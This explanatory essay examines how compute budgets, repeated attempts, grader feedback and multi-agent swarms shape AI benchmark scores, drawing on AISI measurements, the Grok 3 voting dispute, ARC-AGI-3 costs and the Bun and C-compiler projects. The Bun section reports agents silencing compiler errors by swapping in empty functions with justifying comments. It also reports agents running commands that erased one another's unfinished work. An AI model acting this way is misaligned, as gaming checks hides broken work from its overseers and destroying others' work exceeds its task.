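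### The AI Security Institute's measurements

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, published a study in June 2026 that measured several of these effects together. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's existing results for ten models on one cybersecurity benchmark and five models on another. The study covered twelve models in all, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026.

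They measured computing power in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Each run had a limit:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 jobs at a computer's command line | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering problems | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 10 million |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 100 health conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | 10 million |
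| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 hacking exercises with a hidden "flag" to find | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | 100 million |

Some of these limits were far higher than usual. Testers typically allow 1 million tokens on FrontierMath and 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

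Each model did ten runs of every task on these five benchmarks. In five runs, it received only confirmation that an answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback from an outside verifier on whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

Even the runs without feedback had some outside help, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. A model could submit a correct answer, replace it with a wrong one and still get credit. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't fall, because the models kept their correct answers. A small pilot suggested that a second model could recover much of the lost score on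 some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

The next table gives the average results on the five main benchmarks. The first three columns of figures show the gains, in percentage points, from raising the usual token limit and from letting models submit more than once. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | More tokens | More answers, no feedback | More answers, with feedback | One run → ten runs |
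|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| HealthBench | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% → 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% → 72.0% |

More tokens helped a lot on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, though the gain varied widely between models. They hardly helped on HealthBench or on the two software benchmarks, where testers already allow large budgets. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to show their full ability. Three of the five models were still improving at the end of the simulated network attack.

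Feedback from the grader on whether answers were right had the clearest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra answers added 25 points with feedback and only 9 without it. Feedback also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam with unlimited tries and feedback would therefore depend heavily on that feedback.

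The models made most of the gain from resubmitting with far fewer than 999 answers. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they had made 90% of the gain after three or four answers. Most of their failed runs on these benchmarks ended in repetition, with tokens left unused. Reaching 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 answers on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, it took 14 without feedback and five with it.

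Splitting the tokens among ten runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers a question without using tools. It helped much less on the other three, where the model works through a long task with a computer. Ten people with six minutes each may come up with more answers to a quiz question than one person with an hour, but they are unlikely to write a better program. Ten runs overtook one with a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but needed 9 or 10 million on FrontierMath.

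All of these percentages, even the "one run" figures, come from tests that allowed several submissions. Half the runs also included feedback from the grader, so a system that had to choose one answer for itself would probably score lower.

The HealthBench figure needs particular caution because some of the jump from 50.1% to 78.4% may come from lucky marking. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the replies, and McFadyen and colleagues compared a sample of its marks with those of two stronger models. Where the stronger models' marks agreed, GPT-4o-mini overrated 17% of replies by more than a fifth of the full mark and underrated about as many. These errors cancel out in an average mark, as the researchers argue, but ten runs count as a success if any one of them gets a high enough mark, so overrating raises the success rate more than underrating lowers it.

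Marking errors are a much smaller problem on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted one of the 2,186 incorrect answers in the sample. Marking errors accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as successes, but at that rate ten attempts would inflate the score by at most half a percentage point, and a hundred by nearly five.

Newer models generally gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This counts against comparing the AI entrant to a crowd of mediocre students, at least for these models on hard mathematics. But the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

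Testing newer models with the same small budgets as older ones can also hide part of their improvement, because the newer models were better at using large budgets, especially on hard tasks.

### The quarrel over 64 votes

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the model scored 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has fifteen questions with whole-number answers. The company labelled the score "cons@64". Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains that the model tried each question 64 times and only its most frequent answer counted.

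An OpenAI employee complained that people were comparing this with a score his company's o3-mini model had achieved in one attempt, with its reasoning effort set to high. The figures that Data Phoenix collected show why he minded:

| Model | One attempt | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | No figure given |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini when their answers are chosen by a vote over 64 attempts and o3-mini gets one attempt. With one attempt each, o3-mini comes first, followed by Grok 3 mini and then Grok 3. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's. It might have helped o3-mini too, so we can't tell from these figures which model would win if all three were scored by voting. On a single AIME paper, the gap between 86.6% and 93.3% is one question.

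According to Data Phoenix, Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that his company had copied OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of its o3 model supports his point about industry practice. Its FrontierMath chart had a dark bar at about 7% and a lighter one at 25%, with no explanation of the difference. But showing scores that aren't comparable side by side misleads readers, regardless of which company did it first.

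Grok 3's use of voting wasn't cheating, because the system chose its final answers without an answer key. xAI also named the method, although few readers would have known what "cons@64" meant. The 93.3% score is a fair measure of what the model could do with 64 attempts at each question, but a poor measure of how it compares with a rival or a student who had one. It's also unclear whether customers could get that performance, because xAI told them to press a "Think" button to use the model's reasoning but didn't say whether this would produce 64 attempts or one.

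An honest report would state the number of attempts, the rule that selected the final answer, the computing budget and whether anything with access to the correct answers helped the system. Any chart that ranks competitors should compare them under the same allowance, or at least include everyone's single-attempt score. The same applies to human baselines. If the people answered once and alone, their score should be compared with the system's score from one attempt, while a 64-vote score should be compared with the majority answer of 64 people.

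Published results often leave these details out. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards, that reported scores on their seven benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 34 didn't give the number of independent runs per task, and 28 didn't give the number of answers allowed in each run. They recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets, so readers can see whether performance has levelled off.

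ARC Prize had already reported o3's scores at two levels of computing power in December 2024. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet gave a score of 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Readers can therefore judge whether a gain of about 12 points justifies the extra computing. xAI's own reporting had improved by the time it released Grok 4. Scientific American gives separate scores for the model alone (25.4%), with tools (38.6%) and in a multi-agent version (44.4%). The regular model cost $30 a month and the multi-agent package $300, so customers could see that the highest score came from the more expensive product.

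## Groups of agents as a single contestant

The members of a swarm divide the work, share partial results and correct one another, while the attempts in parallel sampling are separate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether any run reads another run's output. If none does, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote produces the answer, the system has only taken more samples.

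This test puts some modest systems in the same class as swarms. Ten separate attempts count as a group if an eleventh run reads them all and picks the best, even though the first ten did not communicate. Most swarms involve far more contact between agents.

### Inside a swarm

In May 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner used a swarm to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. He works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier, and the agents were copies of Anthropic's model Claude. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the work went roughly like this:

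1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Other agents then went through the code and recorded when the program should release each piece of memory.
2. Worker agents translated the 1,448 files, with the guide to follow.
3. The agents communicated mainly through shared files. When a check of the translated code found about 16,000 errors, for example, software wrote them to a list and divided the list among 64 agents.
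4. Two reviewers examined each change. They were separate copies of Claude that saw the new code but not the worker's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume the code was wrong.
5. Another agent made the corrections and merged the result into the shared code. Any test that still failed became a new task.

In one case, a reviewer caught a translation that would have made the program release the same memory twice, which can crash it. The faulty code looked plausible and had passed the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program.

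Anthropic's guide to projects of this kind adds that a third agent decides when the two reviewers disagree. It also recommends letting only one process rebuild the program, so that dozens of agents don't all start the same slow job. Two minutes into the full translation, Sumner's agents were running commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid those commands.

A swarm can work without a planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that each chose their own next job and claimed it by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the software tracking the files made the second one choose another.

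### Counting contestants

Anyone who complains that a swarm entered an individual event as a team needs a way to count contestants. A group of agents might count as one because its members all run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns during training. It might also count as one because its members share a goal, because they submit a single answer, or because one party is responsible for the result. These criteria give different verdicts on some awkward cases:

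| Case | Same weights | One goal | One answer | One party responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model work on one exam paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two copies of a model play each other at chess | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| A user combines the answers of models from three rival companies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model calls a fresh copy of itself for help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
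| A person writes a report with two assistants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sharing the same weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group of agents to count as one contestant. Two copies of a model that play chess against each other are two players, just as identical twins taking an exam are two candidates. But a customer who buys a product built from three companies' models will judge it as one product.

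The other three criteria work better, but they are too broad. A person with two assistants meets all three, since they have one goal, hand in one report and take the blame if it is wrong. A university team at a programming contest meets them too. The criteria identify an entrant, meaning whoever should get the mark, but an entrant can be a team. Riehl's complaint is that the AI was one entrant made up of many contestants, so pointing out that it handed in a single paper doesn't answer her.

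A model that calls itself is the hardest case because it meets all four criteria and still looks like a group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single agent as one with a single "reasoning locus", meaning that one running copy of a model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one continuous loop. Under this definition, a model that criticises its own draft is still one agent. If it gives part of the problem to a fresh copy and reads the copy's report, there are two loops, and the copy has only the context it was given.

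The best guide to whether a system is an individual or a team therefore seems to be what each part can see. Exam rules make roughly the same distinction, since a student may talk to herself but not to her neighbour. The boundary isn't precise, though, because an agent whose harness has summarised its earlier history also works from a report, much like someone who takes over a task with only a colleague's notes.

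### Notebooks and judges

Some philosophers would object to drawing the line around a single stream of thought. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without question. They also suggest that another person could play the same part for someone who relied on them in that way.

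An agent whose reports a lead agent always accepts might pass this test. Sumner's reviewers would fail it, because they were useful only while they distrusted the workers. They were more like colleagues than a notebook. Even if a whole swarm formed one extended mind, that wouldn't settle whether it may enter an exam, because exams often ban notebooks.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms views about the world, has goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Consistency is harder for groups than it sounds. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

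| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges has consistent views, but when they vote on each question separately, the majority finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that he isn't liable. The court can't defend that combination, because breaking a valid contract would make him liable. One remedy is to vote only on the first two questions and let the answers determine the verdict. The court then finds him liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent may hold views that most of its members reject. This is one reason they treat such a group as an agent and not merely a collection of people.

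The same problem can arise in AI systems. If agents vote separately on each step of a proof, the winning steps may not fit together, even when every agent's own proof is coherent. Counting votes alone would not reveal this. The Bun swarm was closer to a group agent in this respect, because the compiler and the tests exposed many contradictions between the agents' work, and the agents had to fix them.

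But companies and courts can also be group agents on this account. If a swarm is one agent in the way that a company is, Riehl can reply that companies don't compete in the Olympiad.

Nick Bostrom treats unity as a matter of degree. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind across many general fields. He expects collectives to do best on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel and checked separately. He also suggests that a collective could become a single mind if its members were integrated closely enough. Sixteen agents that leave each other text files are much less closely integrated than that.

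### Whether groups add anything

A group nearly always uses more computing power than one agent, so beating a single attempt proves little. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how much more. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest answers before replying. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, the debate costs as much as this many separate attempts:

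KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Five agents debating for two rounds write ten answers. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers. If answers are as long as the question, r is 0.5, and this reading takes as much compute as ten more attempts. The debate should therefore be compared with a vote over 20 attempts. With ten agents, it should be compared with a vote over 65.

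Large groups of agents need a lot of computation because their members have to read each other's messages. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that as a group grows, each agent uses most of its computing allowance to read these messages and has little left for thinking. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes its name from the engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. On one set of hard exam questions, it found that a debate among 30 copies of a small model used 12 times as many input tokens per "effective agent" as having each copy correct its own answer. The count of effective agents discounts redundant members.

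Debate can also make the answers worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which five agents answered questions and then debated them. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt scored 67.0%, a majority vote over the agents' first answers, given before they had read one another's, scored 74.7%, and the debate scored 71.5%. The debate beat a single attempt by more than four points, but it used more computation than the vote and scored about three points lower.

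A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60% of the agents start out right, 66% are right after one round (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). If 80% start out right, the share falls to 78%. With these chances, discussion stops helping once three quarters of the agents are right, so a strong model has less to gain from a debate than a weak one.

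The 2026 comparisons at equal compute disagree. Wunderlich and colleagues tested voting, debate and mixture-of-agents with Llama 3.1. In mixture-of-agents, several runs answer the question, further runs read all the answers and write improved ones, and a last run combines them. Voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4% with comparable compute. These differences are small for a test of 1,000 questions. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose each method's best setting on the same questions that produced the scores, which favours methods with more settings to try.

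Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran both methods on the same benchmark with an open-weight model. Neither beat a vote that used as many tokens, and debate scored 1.5 points lower than the vote. He also audited nine published studies. Eight compared groups with single agents that had several samples or a matched budget, and the groups scored lower in every one, by about four points on average. Groups scored higher in the ninth, which used a different kind of baseline.

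Tran and Kiela (2026) offer an explanation in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where a film director's father was born. An agent's message to another agent is drawn from material the first agent already had, so it can omit information but can't add any. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the original material as with the message.

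The two Stanford researchers gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of "thinking tokens". The single agent was the best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest (100 tokens), at which the models barely reasoned. The count excluded the tokens agents spent reading instructions and messages, an omission that if anything favoured the teams.

No model is an ideal reader, however, and models can lose track of details in a long text. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams did better than a single agent when the researchers badly corrupted the input, because dividing the work helped filter out the noise. Weaker models also gained more from working in teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that the argument about lost clues concerns information, while real models also improve when they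 compute for longer. Talking to each other is one way to do that, and only experiments can show whether it works well.

Groups have a clearer advantage when the work itself divides. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table compares a single agent with the best of four kinds of team on four of their six benchmarks:

| Task | One agent | Best team |
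|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, several agents could research different aspects of a merger at once. In Minecraft, one agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item in three steps. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to check the inventory, which all of them could already see.

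The worst Minecraft result, 17.0%, came from agents that worked separately, and the last step joined their outputs without comparing or voting on them, so this result is not evidence against ensembles that vote. On a software repair benchmark, every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent, though the test had only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and they matched the maximum number of steps rather than the number of tokens.

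Later experiments with other tasks mostly found that teams did about as well as single agents. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent each completed 73.9% of a set of simulated household tasks, even when the team had two to three times the computing power. In *The More the Better?* (2026), teams reviewing financial documents caught more of the planted errors with three of four models but raised more false alarms with all four, so their overall accuracy barely changed. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of Claude Opus 4.7 with little guidance scored the same as one agent because the lead agent rarely delegated work.

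All these experiments used mostly copies of one model, or models with similar training. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that this misses the main benefit of groups, because scientific communities make progress when their members think differently. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived because a few researchers kept working on it. Singer and Garzino Demo add that benchmarks discourage companies from building diverse groups by ranking single models. They base their argument on the history of science and mathematical models of problem-solving, and accept that current swarms lack this kind of diversity.

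It is unclear how diverse a group of models can be. The essay *The Ensemble Age* cites an experiment in which three different models scored 91% on school mathematics after debating, while three copies of one of them scored 82%. But it also cites a study in which 25 models each gave 50 metaphors about time, and almost all of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Models from rival companies may be more alike than their brand names suggest.

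### The compiler and Bun

The best-known achievements of swarms are large software projects, which divide well. They also show how much the people in charge contributed.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of most standard test suites. But it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. The agents had no internet access, though their training had probably included the code of existing compilers.

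Carlini didn't direct the agents while they worked, but he specified parts of the design, wrote the harness, collected and wrote tests, and gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code. He says most of his effort went into the tests and the feedback the agents received. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed by the result. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates writing code.

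Carlini's most important contribution came when the agents began trying to compile Linux. Until then, each could work on a different failing test. Linux was one enormous task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so different agents found different bugs. The agents had been stuck because nobody had divided the task, and a person had to find a way to divide it. *The Ensemble Age* instead blames a lack of diversity among the agents, but they were just as identical after Carlini's change, and they made progress again.

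The Bun project was larger, with 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with around 64 agents at the busiest times. The finished change added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. All of Bun's existing tests passed before Sumner merged it. The new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Anthropic now ships the new version in Claude Code, its programming tool, and Willison found it in his own copy.

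One engineer, Sumner, supervised the whole project. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure. He read the guide, and for most of the 11 days he monitored the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents were getting rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify these workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running.

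The agents also inherited a complete working program to translate and a test suite with over a million checks, which automatically caught every mistake it covered. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody tested that estimate, and his employer sells the model.

Both projects show that a swarm can finish sooner than one agent. If all 64 agents had worked throughout the 11 days of the Bun port, one agent would have needed almost two years to do the same amount of work. But neither project tested a single agent with the same budget, so they don't show that a swarm can do what one agent can't. In both projects a person used agents as assistants, so "one engineer and up to 64 agents ported Bun" describes the achievement better than "an AI ported Bun".

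### A team in an individual event

The natural reply to Riehl is that software, unlike people, can copy itself. If copying is one of a model's abilities, forbidding it would be as unfair as forbidding a grandmaster to use the openings she has memorized.

This reply has some merit. Copies of a model share the same knowledge and the same gaps, so their success is better evidence of what each copy knows than a human team's success would be of what any one student knows. When the goal is to get a job done, the reply is correct. A client who wants a program translated can run 64 copies, as Sumner did, and has no reason to care that an engineer can't be copied.

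A grandmaster remembers without outside help, but a model needs people to pay for each copy and write the harness that divides the work among them. If an Olympiad student could split into six for a four-and-a-half-hour exam, she would bring in no outside knowledge, but she would have 27 hours of thinking time and six separate trains of thought that could compare notes. Organisers who forbid students to confer would have good reason to stop her. So if a score is supposed to show how well a system reasons under the students' conditions, the objection that a swarm is a team is valid, even if all its members are identical.

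The equal-budget experiments suggest that more of her advantage comes from the extra hours of thinking than from conferring. On problems that every member can read in full, a group of copies usually does no better than one agent, or a simple vote, with the same amount of computing. Olympiad organisers could therefore avoid deciding what counts as one contestant by limiting the total hours of thinking across all the copies.

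## Equal resources: time, money and energy

Olympiad organisers who limited a system's total hours of thinking would have to define an hour of machine thinking. The same model writes more in an hour on faster chips, and how quickly it solves a problem also depends on its harness, the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra solved in two different harnesses, ARC Prize found that the model finished about 3.7 times faster in the one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

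The organisers could set the limit in dollars or kilowatt-hours instead, or try to match how much each side had practised. Whichever they choose, something else stays unequal:

| Held equal | What can still differ | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | How many copies work at once | The machine |
| Total working time | How much each side does in an hour | In a 2024 test, the machine on short budgets and people on long ones |
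| Money | Wages, chip prices and discounts | Whoever is cheaper for that task |
| Energy | Everything except the power used | People, by a very wide margin |
| Prior experience | What counts as experience | Disputed |

In a July note on measuring the ability of AI agents, METR (2026) treats a score as a function of the resources used, which may be money, tokens or hours. A tester can compare scores at a fixed level of resources, or compare the resources needed to reach a fixed score. If extra resources hardly change the score, METR thinks it is fine to report the score alone. If the score keeps rising, it means little unless readers know how much the tester used. METR considers money the more natural unit for putting people and agents on one graph.

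### What a game costs

These measures can be applied to the ARC-AGI-3 results because ARC Prize published the cost of each Astra run. The run that scored 62.7% in the Standard harness cost $26,098 and used a hidden set of games that ARC Prize calls Semi-Private. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the Semi-Private set can contain at most 110. The run therefore cost at least $237 per game, or $475 if the set had only 55. The 99.9% run in the Provider Adapter harness cost $18,817, or at least $171 per game.

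ARC Prize says it paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games. That is about $12.78 per attempt, before a $5 bonus for each game completed. Its earlier post gives the session fee as about $130, or about $14.44 per attempt, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

But people completed only 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. METR's note describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. At $12.78 per attempt, each completed game cost about $30 in fees, or $35 with the bonus. Astra's score of 99.9% means it completed almost everything, so its cost per completed game was about the same as its cost per attempt.

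| | Cost per game |
|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness (62.7%) | At least $237 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter harness (99.9%) | At least $171 |
| Human tester, per game attempted | About $12.78 |
| Human tester, per game completed | About $35 |
| Electricity to run the tester's brain | About $0.0007 |

People were therefore cheaper than Astra. Its better run cost at least 13 times as much as a human attempt, but perhaps only five times as much as a human success. The second ratio assumes that the hidden games were about as hard for people as the public ones. It also depends on location, because ARC Prize tested people in San Francisco and paid them about $77 an hour. In a cheaper city, the same human performance would have cost less and the ratio would have been higher.

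ARC Prize calculated the last figure in the table by assuming that a brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It argues that energy is a closer comparison with AI, because most of a tester's fee pays for her time and her willingness to take part. But the price of running Astra is a commercial one, which has to help pay for chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity. The brain's figure also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the tester's body and the years it took to raise her.

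A proper comparison would use the electricity Astra consumed. But even if electricity made up only 1% of its bill, at the same price per kilowatt-hour, the cheaper of the two runs would have used over 2,500 times as much energy per game as a tester's brain. People use less energy per game than Astra under almost any plausible assumption.

At its maximum reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. It needed less experience of each game than humans did to work out what to do, but far more energy to use that experience.

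Astra also cost less to run when it was allowed to think more, so restricting its thinking to make the contest fairer would have raised the cost. In the Standard harness, the run with reasoning set to "none" cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while the run at maximum effort cost about half as much and scored nearly twice as high. This is probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves, and each move costs money.

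### Two hours or thirty-two

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with human experts on research tasks in machine learning. *Technical Performance*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems when both had 32 hours.

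Both sides could divide their hours among several attempts, so part of the experts' lead at 32 hours may have come from picking the best one. Critics usually object to this advantage when AI systems have it.

METR has since proposed a measure for results of this kind, the "expenditure horizon", which is the largest budget at which an agent still matches or beats people with the same budget. For the best agents on RE-Bench in 2024, it was somewhere between two and 32 hours.

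Giving each side equal money instead of equal hours could have changed the winner. If an expert costs $100 an hour and an agent $10, then $320 buys 32 hours of the agent's work or just over three of the expert's. The experts needed far more than three hours to pull ahead by a wide margin, so equal budgets would probably have favoured the agent.

These figures describe models that are now several generations old. According to METR's note, agents still do better on small budgets and people on large ones for most tasks, though this could change. The note's example is RE-Bench, so this is more a researcher's judgement than a new measurement.

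The experts' lead may shrink because, according to the same note, new models seem to improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Developers have also moved on to longer comparisons. According to METR, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model's scores with those that people achieved after, for example, eight or 40 hours of work. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the expenditure horizon will no longer have a finite value, but testers could still ask how much more a person would cost than an agent for the same score.

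### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many remain unsolved. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI turned 68 of them into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a leading journal. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

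Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports results for five models, which each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra make further attempts, often with more money or a different harness. Over all the attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

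| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The whole effort cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five important open problems solved. The official run cost about $10,000 per solved problem. A company with these results could truthfully announce that its model had solved all five problems for $1,586, by counting only the cheapest success on each.

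Most of the money went on failures. Of the 63 problems Astra never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, for a total of 172 attempts. A reader who heard only about the successes would think that Astra solves most of the open problems it tries. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They credit Tao with the point, made in a lecture that year, that AI companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose attempts or costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) likewise complains that the most impressive results came from inside AI companies that had revealed little about how they got them.

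Even a published budget can be inaccurate. OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness calculated its costs using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which removed a third solution, the $405 disproof of problem 1. They put the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000, which is what 68 attempts would cost at $300 each, but the actual attempts must have cost about $37,000.

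The correction could not undo every effect of the mistake. Astra could check its remaining budget, but the meter showed about $140 left when Astra had actually spent $300. With the correct figure, Astra might have worked differently. METR notes that people also plan differently for a week's work than for a day's, and recommends telling both sides their budgets in advance.

Other benchmarks measure resources in other units. For a related set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a limit of one million output tokens per attempt, with four attempts at each problem. Compared with an equal limit in dollars, an equal token limit favours models whose tokens are more expensive, so the two rules could rank the same models differently.

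Nobody has measured what people could do with the same money. At $100 an hour, $220,000 would pay a mathematician for a little over a year of full-time work. It seems unlikely that one mathematician could solve five of these problems in that time, but nobody has paid one to try all 68. Nobody knows how much effort people had already put into the problems, either. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and there is no record of how many people have worked on it since or for how long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page cited this uncertainty about human effort as one reason earlier AI solutions were hard to interpret when it introduced its set of open problems.

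The AI systems also had to translate their proofs into Lean, a step that human mathematicians usually skip. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library lacked. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it lacked the resources to translate.

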